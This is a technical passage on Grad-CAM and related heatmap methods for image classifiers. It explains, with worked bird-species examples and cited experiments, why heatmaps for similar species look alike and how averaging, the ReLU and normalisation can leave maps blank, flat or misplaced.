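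LayerCAM takes no more computation than Grad-CAM, and it makes earlier layers usable. Qiu and colleagues ran nearly the same test as Lee and colleagues on VGG-16, blurring the cooler half of each of 2,000 ImageNet pictures. When they moved from a 14 × 14 grid to a 56 × 56 one, the average drop in probability grew from 44.5% to 83.8% for Grad-CAM, but only from 24.3% to 30.8% for LayerCAM.

Keeping every gradient also keeps the noise that Grad-CAM smooths out by averaging. Qiu and colleagues' other tests gave mixed results on how much this matters. In the deletion test, LayerCAM's score improved slightly on finer grids, from 0.100 to 0.085 (lower is better). In the reverse test, which starts from a blurred picture and restores the hottest pixels first, its score worsened from 0.566 to 0.513 (higher is better). The fine maps may pick out pixels the network needs but scatter them too thinly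 for it to recognise the object from those pixels alone.

LayerCAM has also scored well on birds, but perhaps not because its maps show finer detail. Belharbi and colleagues compared boxes drawn from heatmaps with the annotated boxes in CUB-200-2011. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 63.3, slightly above the 59.7 for a baseline that assumes the bird is in the centre, and LayerCAM scored 72.6. But the last layer of these networks had a 28 × 28 grid for both methods, and the classifiers ended in global average pooling, which gives all positions of a channel the same gradient. If both maps came from that layer, LayerCAM differed only in ignoring the channels that count against the class. That usually spreads the heat over more of the bird, which helps to draw a box around it but not to find its beak. Belharbi and colleagues had also selected the networks for localisation, and the ResNet-50 versions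 named only 42.2% (Grad-CAM) and 51.2% (LayerCAM) of the birds correctly.

### Combining layers

Another approach takes the location from the early layers and the class from the late ones. Jiang and colleagues merge LayerCAM maps from several depths. *Poly-CAM* (2022) describes a similar scheme, in which a map from one early layer has heat all over the picture, but a map combining several layers is sharper and stays on the features of the class.

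Merging maps from different layers helps only if the individual maps are good. Rebuffi and colleagues tried several ways of weighting the layers and reported the best result for each method. In the pointing game, Grad-CAM's accuracy hardly changed on ResNet-50 (90.3% to 90.5%) and fell from 86.6% to 80.6% on VGG-16. A method that multiplies gradient and activation at each position, much like LayerCAM, improved on both networks, but by at most one percentage point. With VGG-16 on harder images, it improved more, from 74.5% to 77.4%.

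FG-CAM, the method of Qiu and colleagues, never computes a heatmap from an early layer alone. It starts with the ordinary Grad-CAM weights at the last layer, multiplies each feature map by its weight, and keeps the products separate instead of adding them up. It then hands the importance $I_j$ of each value back to the values $x_i$ in the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$I_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^{+}\,x_i}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^{+}\,x_{i'}}\; I_j,$$

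where $w_{ij}^{+}$ is the weight that connects the two values, or zero if that weight is negative. If a value with an importance of 6 came from two earlier values that contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The program repeats this until it reaches the grid it wants, which can be the pixels themselves.

In the blurring test, FG-CAM's results stayed almost the same as the grid became finer, with probability falling by 18.7% at 14 × 14 and 19.7% at 56 × 56. Comparing this with Grad-CAM's 83.8% at 56 × 56 overstates FG-CAM's advantage, because hardly anyone would use Grad-CAM at that layer. At the last layer of the same kind of network, Lee and colleagues measured 23.2% for Grad-CAM on a slightly different set of images. FG-CAM therefore has much higher resolution and is perhaps a few percentage points more faithful, but it needs a backward pass with its own rules for each type of layer.

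Another option is to train a second network to do the upscaling. *F-CAM* attaches a decoder to the classifier and trains it on pixels sampled from the coarse heatmap, together with the colours of the photograph and assumptions about the object's size. With Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, this raised the box score for birds from 63.3 to 80.8. But the sharp outlines come partly from the colours and size assumptions, and the training pushes the heat outwards to the edge of the bird. This is useful for cutting birds out of photographs, but someone looking for a wing bar needs the heat concentrated on that small part.

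### What a finer grid leaves unchanged

On a network with global average pooling, the Grad-CAM maps for species A and species B use the same feature maps and differ only in the weights. Before the ReLU, the difference between them at any position is

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k \big(w_k^A - w_k^B\big)\,A^k_{ij}.$$

Where only the blue-plumage channel responds and both species have the same weight for it, the difference between their heatmaps is zero on a grid of any size. A finer grid therefore cannot remove shared evidence. FG-CAM has the same limit because the class enters its calculation only through the last layer's weights, so two species with the same weights get the same map at every resolution.

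Zhang and colleagues masked the hottest 5% of pixels in bird photographs and measured how much more the confidence fell for the named species than for the most similar one. On CUB-200-2011, the difference was 0.101 for Grad-CAM and 0.106 for LayerCAM. Using Grad-CAM's averaged weights to explain the difference between similar species raised it to 0.112. The three figures are close, and the comparison tests LayerCAM's weights more than it tests a finer grid. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, credit FG-CAM with clear maps on fine-grained tasks but say that such methods still have trouble explaining a choice between classes with similar features.

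## Why similar species get nearly the same heatmap

Grad-CAM heatmaps for two species on the same bird photograph differ only in their channel weights. Similar species usually have similar weights on the channels that respond to most of the bird. Their weights differ mainly on channels that respond to a few small marks, and those channels add little to the overall heatmap.

### Splitting the weights

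On a network with global average pooling, Grad-CAM before the ReLU is CAM's map times a constant. Let the vector $w_c$ hold the weights of species $c$, one per channel, and let the vector $A(p)$ hold the values of all the channels at position $p$. CAM's map is then

$$M_c(p) = w_c^{\top} A(p).$$

Now take a group of similar species. Let $u$ be the average of their weight vectors, and let $r_c = w_c - u$ be the remainder for species $c$. The map splits in the same way:

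$$M_c(p) = u^{\top} A(p) + r_c^{\top} A(p).$$

The part with $u$ is the same for every species in the group. If it is much larger than the remainder over most of the bird, the heatmaps look alike even if the network tells the species apart well.

Suppose a bird is half as wide and half as high as the picture, so it fills about 12 cells of a 7 × 7 grid. A blue-plumage channel has the value 1 on all 12 cells, and a wing-bar channel has the value 1 on one of them. Species A has weights of 5 and 1 on the two channels, and species B has weights of 5 and −1. The two weight vectors average (5, 0), which leaves remainders of (0, 1) for A and (0, −1) for B.

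| Cells | Shared part | Remainder for A | Remainder for B | Map for A | Map for B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 body cells | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wing-bar cell | 5 | 1 | −1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 37 background cells | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before normalisation, the two maps differ only at the wing bar, but this is hard to see in the finished heatmaps. Normalisation divides the map for A by 6 and the map for B by 5. A then has 0.83 on the body and 1 on the wing bar, while B has 1 on the body and 0.8 on the wing bar. Both heatmaps show a warm patch in the shape of a bird. Comparing their colours would not isolate the wing bar, because normalisation has also created a difference on the body, where the evidence for the two species is identical.

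The classifier can still be confident when the two heatmaps are nearly the same. Each logit is the average of its map, 61/49 for A and 59/49 for B. The difference is only 0.04, so softmax gives A 51% and B 49% if no other species comes close. If all the weights were 100 times as large, the difference would be 4.1 and A would get 98%, but the normalised heatmaps would not change.

### Blue Grosbeak and Grandala

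In the best-known real case, from *Finer-CAM*, Zhang and colleagues computed two Grad-CAM heatmaps for a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak, one for that species and one for the Grandala. The heatmaps were nearly identical, with most of the heat on the body. Both species have blue bodies and differ mainly in the colour of their wings.

A poor classifier probably doesn't explain the similar heatmaps. CUB-200-2011 has no Grandala, so the example presumably comes from Birds-525, a larger collection that Zhang and colleagues also used. Their classifier correctly identified 95.3% of the birds in that collection, compared with 58.4% in CUB-200-2011.

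Other pictures in the paper show the same pattern. In one, Grad-CAM highlights a bird's yellow neck and chest, although the most similar species also have yellow on their bodies. In another, some of the heat falls on the beach behind the bird. Species that live in the same habitat can share a background as well as a colour, so the evidence they share may be outside the bird.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the matching heatmaps to similarity between the classifier's weights for different classes. They trained a linear classifier on top of CLIP, a network that had already learned to match pictures with captions, and kept CLIP itself fixed. In their supplement, they report the cosine similarity between the weight vectors of each pair of classes, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs had a low similarity, but each class had a few others whose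 weights were much closer to its own.

For the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, however, the first version of the paper gave a cosine of only 0.42 between the weight vectors. This is high for two classes out of hundreds, but it corresponds to an angle of 65 degrees, so the vectors are far from identical. Their similarity alone doesn't explain why the heatmaps match so closely.

The explanation is probably that the cosine counts every channel equally, whereas the heatmap depends on which channels are active in the photograph and over how large an area. This follows from the formula for the map; it is a derivation and not something that Zhang and colleagues measured. Multiply the maps for species $c$ and $d$ at each position and add up the products:

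$$\sum_p M_c(p)\,M_d(p) = w_c^{\top} G\, w_d, \qquad G = \sum_p A(p)A(p)^{\top}.$$

The cosine similarity of the two maps is therefore

$$\cos(M_c, M_d) = \frac{w_c^{\top} G\, w_d}{\sqrt{(w_c^{\top} G\, w_c)(w_d^{\top} G\, w_d)}}.$$

$G$ is a table with one row and one column for each channel. The entry for two channels is large if both are strongly active at the same positions. A channel active over the whole bird has a large entry on the diagonal, so its weights have a large effect on the result. If a channel is inactive in this photograph, its row and column contain only zeros, and its weights have no effect.

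In the example with 12 body cells,

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosine of the two weight vectors is 24/26, or 0.92, and the cosine of the two maps is 0.994. Adding a third channel that responds to a pattern on the spread tail, with a weight of 4 for species A and −4 for species B, lowers the cosine of the weights to 8/42, or 0.19. But in a photograph where the tail is folded, this channel's activation is zero, so neither map changes.

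Differences in area can have a similar effect without any silent channels. Suppose the weights are (1, 1) for A and (1, −1) for B, so the wing bar counts as much as the plumage. The cosine between the weight vectors is 0, but the cosine between the maps is still 0.86 because the plumage covers 12 cells and the wing bar covers one.

Two classes whose weight vectors have a cosine of 0.42 can therefore get nearly identical heatmaps. Finding out whether silent channels or differences in area matter more for the grosbeak would require computing $G$ for that photograph. The formula describes the maps before the ReLU. It also holds for other classifier heads if Grad-CAM's own channel weights replace $w_c$ and $w_d$. This matters for the transformer versions of CLIP, where Grad-CAM's weights may differ from the classifier's.

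The derivation also implies that the similarity of two heatmaps depends on the photograph as well as the species. In a close-up of the wing, where the wing-bar channel is active over a large area, species A and B could get quite different maps from the same network. So a single pair of heatmaps, such as the one for the grosbeak, is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs.

### What the probabilities leave open

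Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so many sets of weights produce the same predictions. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows that these sets of weights can produce very different heatmaps.

Add the same vector $v$ to the weights of every class. Each logit rises by the same amount, $v^{\top}F$, where $F$ is the vector of channel means, so no probability changes. But every map changes, because

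$$M'_c(p) = M_c(p) + v^{\top} A(p).$$

Oh and Noh work through the case where $v$ changes the weight of just one channel, such as the blue-plumage channel in the blue-bird example. The table shows the maps for A and B when every species' blue-plumage weight changes by the same amount.

| Change to every blue-plumage weight | Map for A: body, wing bar | Map for B: body, wing bar | Heat left after ReLU |
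|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 6 | 5, 4 | Whole bird for both |
| +5 | 10, 11 | 10, 9 | Whole bird for both |
| −5 | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | Wing bar for A, none for B |
| −10 | −5, −4 | −5, −6 | None for either |

For each photograph, all four versions of the network give the same probabilities. The difference between the maps before the ReLU is also the same, 2 at the wing bar and 0 elsewhere. But the finished heatmaps range from highlighting the whole bird to highlighting only the wing bar or nothing at all. Oh and Noh call this kind of change between versions, which leaves the probabilities the same, an additive logit shift. When the shift is large enough to turn positive weights negative, so that highlighted regions vanish, they call it sign collapse. They illustrate both with a bee-eater whose probability stays at 0.3 while its heatmap changes completely.

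Earlier work had made the same point about other heatmaps. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding any function of the picture to all the logits can change their pixel gradients arbitrarily without affecting the training loss. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with Grad-CAM by altering a network so that all its logits depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. Grad-CAM then mislocates a football, although the network's probabilities are unchanged. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) extends the argument to HiResCAM, the variant that Draelos and Carin recommend.

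These demonstrations show what is possible, and in the football experiment someone had altered the network deliberately. It is less clear how much of this happens in ordinary training. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that training gives a softmax classifier no reason to relate shifts of all the logits to features of the image. For the last linear layer, the usual training loss also gives it no reason to create such shifts. The gradient of that loss with respect to the logit of class $c$ is

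$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial S_c} = P_c - y_c,$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities add up to 1, so these gradients add up to 0 over all the classes. In plain gradient descent, the changes to the classes' weight vectors therefore cancel, and the average weight vector stays where it was before training. Weight decay, a common addition that pulls all weights towards zero, makes the average smaller. Some optimisers, including the Adam optimiser that Zhang and colleagues used, do not preserve the average exactly.

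An offset common to all the classes is therefore probably small in many ordinary classifiers, and it is unlikely to be the main reason their heatmaps cover whole birds. The probabilities do, however, constrain the weights on evidence that a group of similar species shares. Subtracting 5 from the blue-plumage weights of A and B alone would leave their difference unchanged, but it would make both less likely relative to every brown species. Oh and Noh's argument shows that predictions alone don't determine a single-class heatmap, but it doesn't show that the heat on the blue plumage is arbitrary.

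### How often the heatmaps match

Researchers have measured class sensitivity by comparing heatmaps for two classes on the same image. The results depend heavily on which classes they choose.

Rebuffi and colleagues compared the heatmaps for a network's most likely and least likely classes on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For one picture, these classes were a breed of corgi and a black widow spider. Grad-CAM's two maps were negatively correlated on average, so places that were hot in one tended to be cool in the other. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) reports correlations near or below zero for Grad-CAM in a similar test on two datasets and two networks. Guided backpropagation did worst in that test, with almost identical maps for "cat" and "bed".

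Grad-CAM can clearly distinguish the most likely class from the least likely one, but this is an easy test. With global average pooling, a low logit means a low average for the map, so the map for the least likely class is usually low where the network found strong evidence for the most likely class. A birdwatcher is more likely to compare the network's two best guesses, which both have high logits and may share much of their evidence.

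Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested this harder comparison on four networks pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-Large, a more recent convolutional design. For each network, they sampled 1,000 validation images and kept those it classified correctly. For each remaining image, they computed heatmaps for the most likely and second most likely classes, took the hottest 5% of pixels in each, and measured what share of these pixels the two maps had in common. Two random selections of this size would share about 5% of their pixels.

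They applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the size and direction of each picture's deviation from a chosen value, in this case 50% overlap. The null hypothesis was that the median overlap was at least 50%. A method passed if its overlaps were low enough to reject this hypothesis at p < 0.05.

| Network and layer | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
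| VGG-19 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| DenseNet-201, last convolutional layer | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| DenseNet-201, final normalisation layer | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM failed the test on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-Large. The ConvNeXt-Large result, a p-value of 0.87, is inconclusive, because failing to reject a hypothesis does not prove it. On ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the p-values round to 1. Because the test is one-sided, this means the overlaps were above 50% so consistently that a test in the opposite direction would have been highly significant. Grad-CAM's two maps therefore typically shared more than half of their hottest pixels on these two networks, though an overlap of 60% would still leave room for a visible difference. LayerCAM also failed on both, so giving each position its own weight did not solve the problem there.

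DenseNet-201 looks like an exception. Grad-CAM passed on its last convolutional layer, and passed again when Williamson and colleagues retrained the network from five different random starts on CIFAR-100, a dataset of 32-pixel-wide images. They found that fewer than 20 of the layer's channels were active for a typical class, compared with several hundred in the other networks. They suggest that a few selective channels keep the classes distinct.

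The last convolutional layer may have few active channels simply because it is small. In the standard design of DenseNet-201, each layer adds only 32 channels to a stack, and the classifier head receives the whole stack of 1,920. Twenty active channels out of 32 would be 62%, which is not sparse. At the final normalisation layer, which covers the whole stack, the number of active channels peaked at around 1,050, or 55%. A heatmap from the last convolutional layer therefore leaves out more than 98% of the channels that the classifier uses. The two classes may have different weights on the remaining channels, but that difference is a poor guide to the evidence as a whole.

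When Williamson and colleagues moved to the normalisation layer, Grad-CAM failed with a p-value of 1. This layer is much closer to the feature maps that CAM would use, so it gives a fairer comparison with the other networks. DenseNet-201 is therefore probably not an exception. The result also means that a user can make Grad-CAM look more class-sensitive by choosing a layer that contains less of the evidence.

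The overlap test also has weaknesses. On a 7 × 7 grid, 5% of the picture is about two and a half cells, so the test mostly compares the peaks of the two maps. In the blue bird example, the wing bar is the hottest cell for species A and the coolest body cell for species B. The hottest pixels of the two maps could overlap by less than half even though the maps have a cosine similarity of 0.994. The test can therefore pass two heatmaps that look the same to a person. It can also fail a pair only because the grid is too coarse to separate two nearby details.

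Score-CAM weights each channel by how much the class score changes when that channel's map is used to mask the image. It passed the test on ResNet-50, although Williamson and colleagues describe its heatmaps for that network as often identical or absent. A blank map has no hottest pixels, so the program selects pixels arbitrarily, and a low overlap with another map is then meaningless.

These pictures come from ImageNet, not a dataset of birds. ImageNet contains many closely related animals, and one of the paper's examples is a water ouzel, but Williamson and colleagues do not report the overlap for similar pairs separately. If shared evidence is the cause, the overlap should be higher for two species of sparrow than for a typical pair of ImageNet classes. Repeating the test on CUB-200-2011 would show whether the overlap is higher for similar species.

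### When a whole-bird heatmap is correct

A heatmap that covers the whole bird may accurately show what produced the logit. If blue plumage supplies most of the Blue Grosbeak logit, a map that highlighted only the wings would leave out most of the evidence behind the score. Zhang and colleagues partly accept this, since they argue that the problem with CAM is its choice of what to explain rather than its method.

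The shared evidence also helps the classifier distinguish species A from less similar species. The example can be extended with a brown sparrow that has a weight of 0 on blue plumage and 1 on the wing bar. Its map has the value 1 at the wing bar and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting it from the map for species A leaves 5 on each of the 12 body cells, including the one with the wing bar. The entire blue body therefore separates species A from the sparrow, and the wing bar contributes nothing. In a dataset of 200 species, most of the other species may be more like the sparrow than like species B.

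The masking results in *CASE* are consistent with this. On VGG-19, masking the hottest 5% of LayerCAM's pixels lowered the network's confidence by 0.154 on average. Masking the same number of pixels from Williamson and colleagues' own method, which suppresses evidence shared by commonly confused classes, lowered it by 0.132. *CASE* suggests that removing shared evidence can reduce confidence more than removing the details that distinguish two classes. The difference is small, though, and LayerCAM had no significant advantage on the other three networks.

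The heatmap is misleading when someone reads it as the reason the network chose one species over a similar one. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) treats the reason for that choice as a separate question, and measures how much a visual concept contributes to the difference between two logits rather than to a single logit. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) draws the same distinction for heatmaps.

An accurate whole-bird heatmap also can't show whether the network has learned to tell the two species apart. Suppose a second network has learned about blue plumage but not the wing bar, so its weights are (5, 0) for both species. Its map for species A has the value 5 on all 12 body cells, while the original network's map has 5 on 11 cells and 6 on the other. Once the maps are stretched and coloured, a person would struggle to tell them apart, although only the original network has any basis for choosing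 between the species.

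## When the heatmap is blank, flat or in the wrong place

A heatmap that covers the whole bird may be accurate, but some heatmaps are wrong because they highlight a place that lowered the score, or show nothing although the network detected plenty of evidence. These errors come from three steps of Grad-CAM: averaging the gradients, applying the ReLU and normalising the heatmap. Averaging causes errors only on some networks, while the ReLU and normalisation can mislead on any network.

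### What averaging the gradients can hide

Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all positions. This loses nothing at the last convolutional layer of networks such as ResNet-50, which have a pooled linear head (global average pooling and one linear layer), because the gradient is already the same at every position in a channel. VGG-16 and AlexNet instead flatten the last feature maps and pass them to a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every position of every channel. A wing bar on the left of the picture can therefore count towards a species while the same wing bar on the right counts against it, and averaging removes this difference.

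One channel with two positions, followed by a single layer, is enough to show two ways this goes wrong.

| Activations | Weights | Effect on the score | Score | Average weight | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 1, −1 | +3, −1 | 2 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 3 | 4, −2 | +4, −6 | −2 | 1 | 1, 3 |

In the top row, the channel raises the score by 3 at one position and lowers it by 1 at the other. The weights average to zero, so the map is blank even though the score is positive. In the bottom row, the average weight is positive, so the map copies the activations and is hottest at the position that lowers the score by 6.

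A real heatmap adds up hundreds of channels, so some of these errors will cancel. The gradient also varies from place to place in the earlier layers of any network, so averaging it can cause the same errors in a ResNet-50 heatmap drawn from one of those layers.

### HiResCAM

HiResCAM, the method Draelos and Carin recommend, multiplies gradient and activation at each position before adding up the channels:

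$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

The ReLU and normalisation follow as usual. In the two examples, the values before the ReLU are (3, −1) and (4, −6), which are the true effects on the score, so the finished heatmaps highlight only the position that raised it. LayerCAM is similar but sets negative gradients to zero first. If one channel adds 3 to the score at some position and another subtracts 5, LayerCAM gives that position a heat of 3, while HiResCAM gives it −2, which the ReLU sets to zero.

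Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for a network with one fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer. The logit of such a network is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_{kij}\,A^k_{ij},$$

so the gradient at each position is the weight $w^c_{kij}$, and HiResCAM's value there is the sum of that position's terms in the logit. The guarantee covers only heatmaps from the last convolutional layer.

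HiResCAM's guarantee also covers fewer useful cases than it may seem to. With a pooled linear head, HiResCAM gives the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM, so it can't improve a heatmap from the last layer of a standard ResNet-50. To compare HiResCAM with Grad-CAM, Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling. The guarantee doesn't cover VGG-16 either, because it has three fully connected layers. The gradient in such a head is valid only while the same hidden units stay on, and removing the evidence at one position may turn some of them off.

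They ran these variants on the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012 and measured the distance between each heatmap and the true effects on the score. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily 0 because its formula also defines the true effects. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. Birds had the second-highest distance on both networks, 2.69 and 2.76. These distances show that averaging changes the map on such networks, but they have no natural scale, so it is hard to tell how visible the change would be.

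Draelos and Carin also showed 250 pairs of heatmaps to paid workers, with five workers answering each question. For birds, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger in 57% of answers and HiResCAM's in 29%. They judged Grad-CAM's to be more focused on the bird in 61% of answers and HiResCAM's in 26%, even though Grad-CAM's map was the one that departed from the network's calculation. Grad-CAM's map also overlapped slightly less with hand-drawn outlines of the birds, at 29.4% against 30.9% for HiResCAM on the same network. Draelos and Carin reject overlap as a test of an explanation, though, because a network may rely on the background.

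### Heat in a region the network cannot use

A stricter test is to make part of the picture irrelevant to the network's output and check whether the heatmap still highlights it. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet with no pooling after the last convolutional layer. That layer has a 14 × 14 grid, and they fixed at zero all weights connecting its bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer. The lowest row still in use is centred about 72 pixels from the top of the picture, and its receptive field extends another 98 pixels down. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, therefore cannot affect any score. The network still classified 66.5% of the validation pictures correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

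They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the usable part and another of the same class in the dead zone. They made one set by joining strips of two photographs, and the other by using an image generator to stack one animal on top of another. They divided the strength of the heatmap in the dead zone by its strength over the whole picture, measuring strength as the square root of the sum of the heatmap's squared values.

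| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

A uniform heatmap would score 49% on this measure, so Grad-CAM did favour the part of the picture that the network used. But the dead zone should have had no heat at all. Score-CAM, which doesn't use gradients, also put heat there, which suggests the cause is giving each channel a single weight. If a channel for fur gets a high weight because of the upper animal, the fur of the lower animal lights up too.

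HiResCAM scored 0 because the gradient is exactly zero in the masked rows. Its map is also empty over 61% of the picture, a much larger area than the dead zone. Some of those pixels influenced the score through the wide receptive fields of the rows above, so HiResCAM correctly shows which cells the classifier head used, but not which pixels influenced the score.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a small network with random weights, one convolutional layer and a classifier head that ignores half of the grid. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected heat is positive even in the ignored half, wherever the picture isn't black. The trained network is better evidence than this theorem, because in such a random network the value before the ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the average must be positive.

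The experiment is an extreme case, though. An ordinary VGG-16 doesn't ignore nine of fourteen rows, and an image with a second animal of the same class in the ignored region is close to the worst one could choose. The experiment proves that Grad-CAM can highlight unused regions on a network with a flattened head, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with a bird classifier.

### Grad-CAM++

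Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) designed *Grad-CAM++*, the best-known modification of Grad-CAM, to make the heatmap cover every instance of a class in a picture, and all of each object instead of parts of it. They argue that Grad-CAM favours channels that are active over a large area. In their invented example, three channels are active at 15, 4 and 2 of 80 positions, and the gradient is 1 where a channel is active and 0 elsewhere. Averaging the gradients gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the small features fade from the map.

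The problem in the example would matter a great deal for wing bars and eye stripes, but it can't arise with a pooled linear head, because Grad-CAM then gives a channel its full weight even if it responds to only one small spot.

Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. Write $g_{ij}$ for the gradient of the logit at one position of channel $k$. The formula in most programs then amounts to

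$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\max(g_{ij},\,0)}{2 + g_{ij}\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}.$$

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found several errors in the derivation of the Grad-CAM++ formula. For example, the derivation treats some quantities that depend on the activations as constants. They also found that the second term in the formula's denominator is usually small, so the factors multiplying the gradients are nearly constant. In one picture, most of these factors lay between about 0.48 and 0.53, and 10,000 ImageNetV2 pictures gave similar results. Normalising the heatmap removes a constant factor, so in practice Grad-CAM++ is Grad-CAM without the negative gradients.

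A few factors were enormous, reaching −1,398,101, because the denominator can come close to zero. Lerma and Lucas call the formula numerically unstable. The instability should rarely affect the heatmap. If the activations have passed through a ReLU, the denominator can approach zero only where the gradient is negative, and the formula sets that gradient to zero.

On a pooled linear head, the formula reduces to

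$$w_k^c\big|_{\text{Grad-CAM++}} = \frac{\max(w_k^c,\,0)}{2 + w_k^c F_k},$$

where the $w_k^c$ on the right is the classifier's own weight and $F_k$ is the channel's mean. Grad-CAM++ therefore drops every channel that counts against the class and slightly reduces those that contribute most. Take species B from the blue-bird example, with weights of 5 for plumage and −1 for the wing bar. Grad-CAM gives 1 on the body and 0.8 on the wing bar. Grad-CAM++ gives 1 on all 12 cells, which removes the only trace of the evidence against species B.

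The original tests of Grad-CAM++ favored this kind of map. Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiplied each ImageNet picture by its heatmap, which darkened the cool areas, and ran VGG-16 again. Confidence fell by an average of 36.8% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% with Grad-CAM. But a wider heatmap leaves more of the picture visible, which improves the result on this test whether or not the extra area mattered. Grad-CAM++ also put more heat in the dead zone than Grad-CAM did. It is a poor choice for finding the mark that separates two sparrows, though it may be a good one for finding three dogs in a photograph.

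### Blank maps

Grad-CAM draws a blank map when the weighted sum of the channels is zero or negative at every position. *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) explains that a negative average weight makes a channel's entire contribution negative, most of all where the channel is most active. If enough channels have negative weights, they outweigh the others everywhere and the ReLU sets the whole map to zero.

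With a pooled linear head, the map's values before the ReLU add up to the logit minus the class's bias. If none of them is positive, the logit can't be higher than the bias, so a blank map is a legitimate result for a species with a low logit. Even the most likely species can have a negative logit. If the logit is above the bias, at least one value must be positive, and a blank map from the last layer indicates a software fault. This constraint doesn't apply to a flattened head, as the example with a score of 2 and an average weight of 0 shows.

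Software can also produce a blank map by computing the gradient of the probability instead of the logit. Lerma and Lucas found programs that do this, and they note that a model from a third party may not give easy access to its logits. If only species A and B are plausible, the gradient of A's probability is

$$\frac{\partial P_A}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = P_A P_B\left(\frac{\partial S_A}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \frac{\partial S_B}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right).$$

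The bracket makes this an explanation of the contrast between the two species, but the factor in front of it, $P_A P_B$, makes the gradient nearly vanish when the network is very confident. The factor is 0.25 when the species are equally likely, about 0.1 when A has a probability of 88%, and less than $10^{-9}$ when A's logit is 21 higher than B's.

Programs often add a small constant to the divisor when normalising a heatmap, to avoid dividing by zero. Normalisation then no longer fully cancels a factor that is the same everywhere. If the constant is $10^{-7}$ and the highest value in the map is $10^{-9}$, the normalised heatmap peaks at about 0.01 instead of 1, and the whole picture is blue.

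Using the logit solves this for a pooled linear head, where the gradient at the last layer is the same for every photograph. In other networks, a hidden layer can saturate as well. *RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(1-x,\,0)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though the output would be 0 instead of 1 if $x$ were 0. The method runs the network on a series of images that fade from blank to the photograph. At each step it multiplies the gradient by the change in activation, then adds up the products to get the channel's weight. The weight therefore includes the effect a feature had before the output levelled off.

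A blank map is easy to overinterpret. In *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules*, Dahes (2025) trained a modified ConvNeXt to classify breast X-rays as normal, benign or malignant. For malignant cases that the network confidently called normal, the Grad-CAM maps showed no relevant activation. Dahes calls this "blindness" and takes it to explain the errors. That may be right, but the paper reports no check of the values before the ReLU or of the size of the gradients. The model ends in a softmax layer and was confident in its wrong answers, so a vanishing gradient could have produced the same maps if Grad-CAM was applied to the probability. Printing the unnormalised map for each class would have helped distinguish these explanations.

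### Flat maps and false contrast

A map can also have nearly the same positive value everywhere. Suppose a bird fills the frame, and one of the grid's 49 cells has a value of 5.02 while the rest have exactly 5. Software that divides by the maximum turns these values into 1 and 0.996, so the heatmap is red from edge to edge. Software that first subtracts the minimum, another common choice, turns them into 1 and 0, so the heatmap has one red spot on a blue background and looks like a precise explanation.

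The even red map is more accurate, although it seems to be the failure. A difference of 0.4% could easily come from the lighting or from the edge of the picture. Subtracting the minimum makes the lowest cell blue even if it contributed almost as much as the highest. Any network can produce this kind of map, and a colour bar with the original values would show how small the differences are.

### How often this happens with birds

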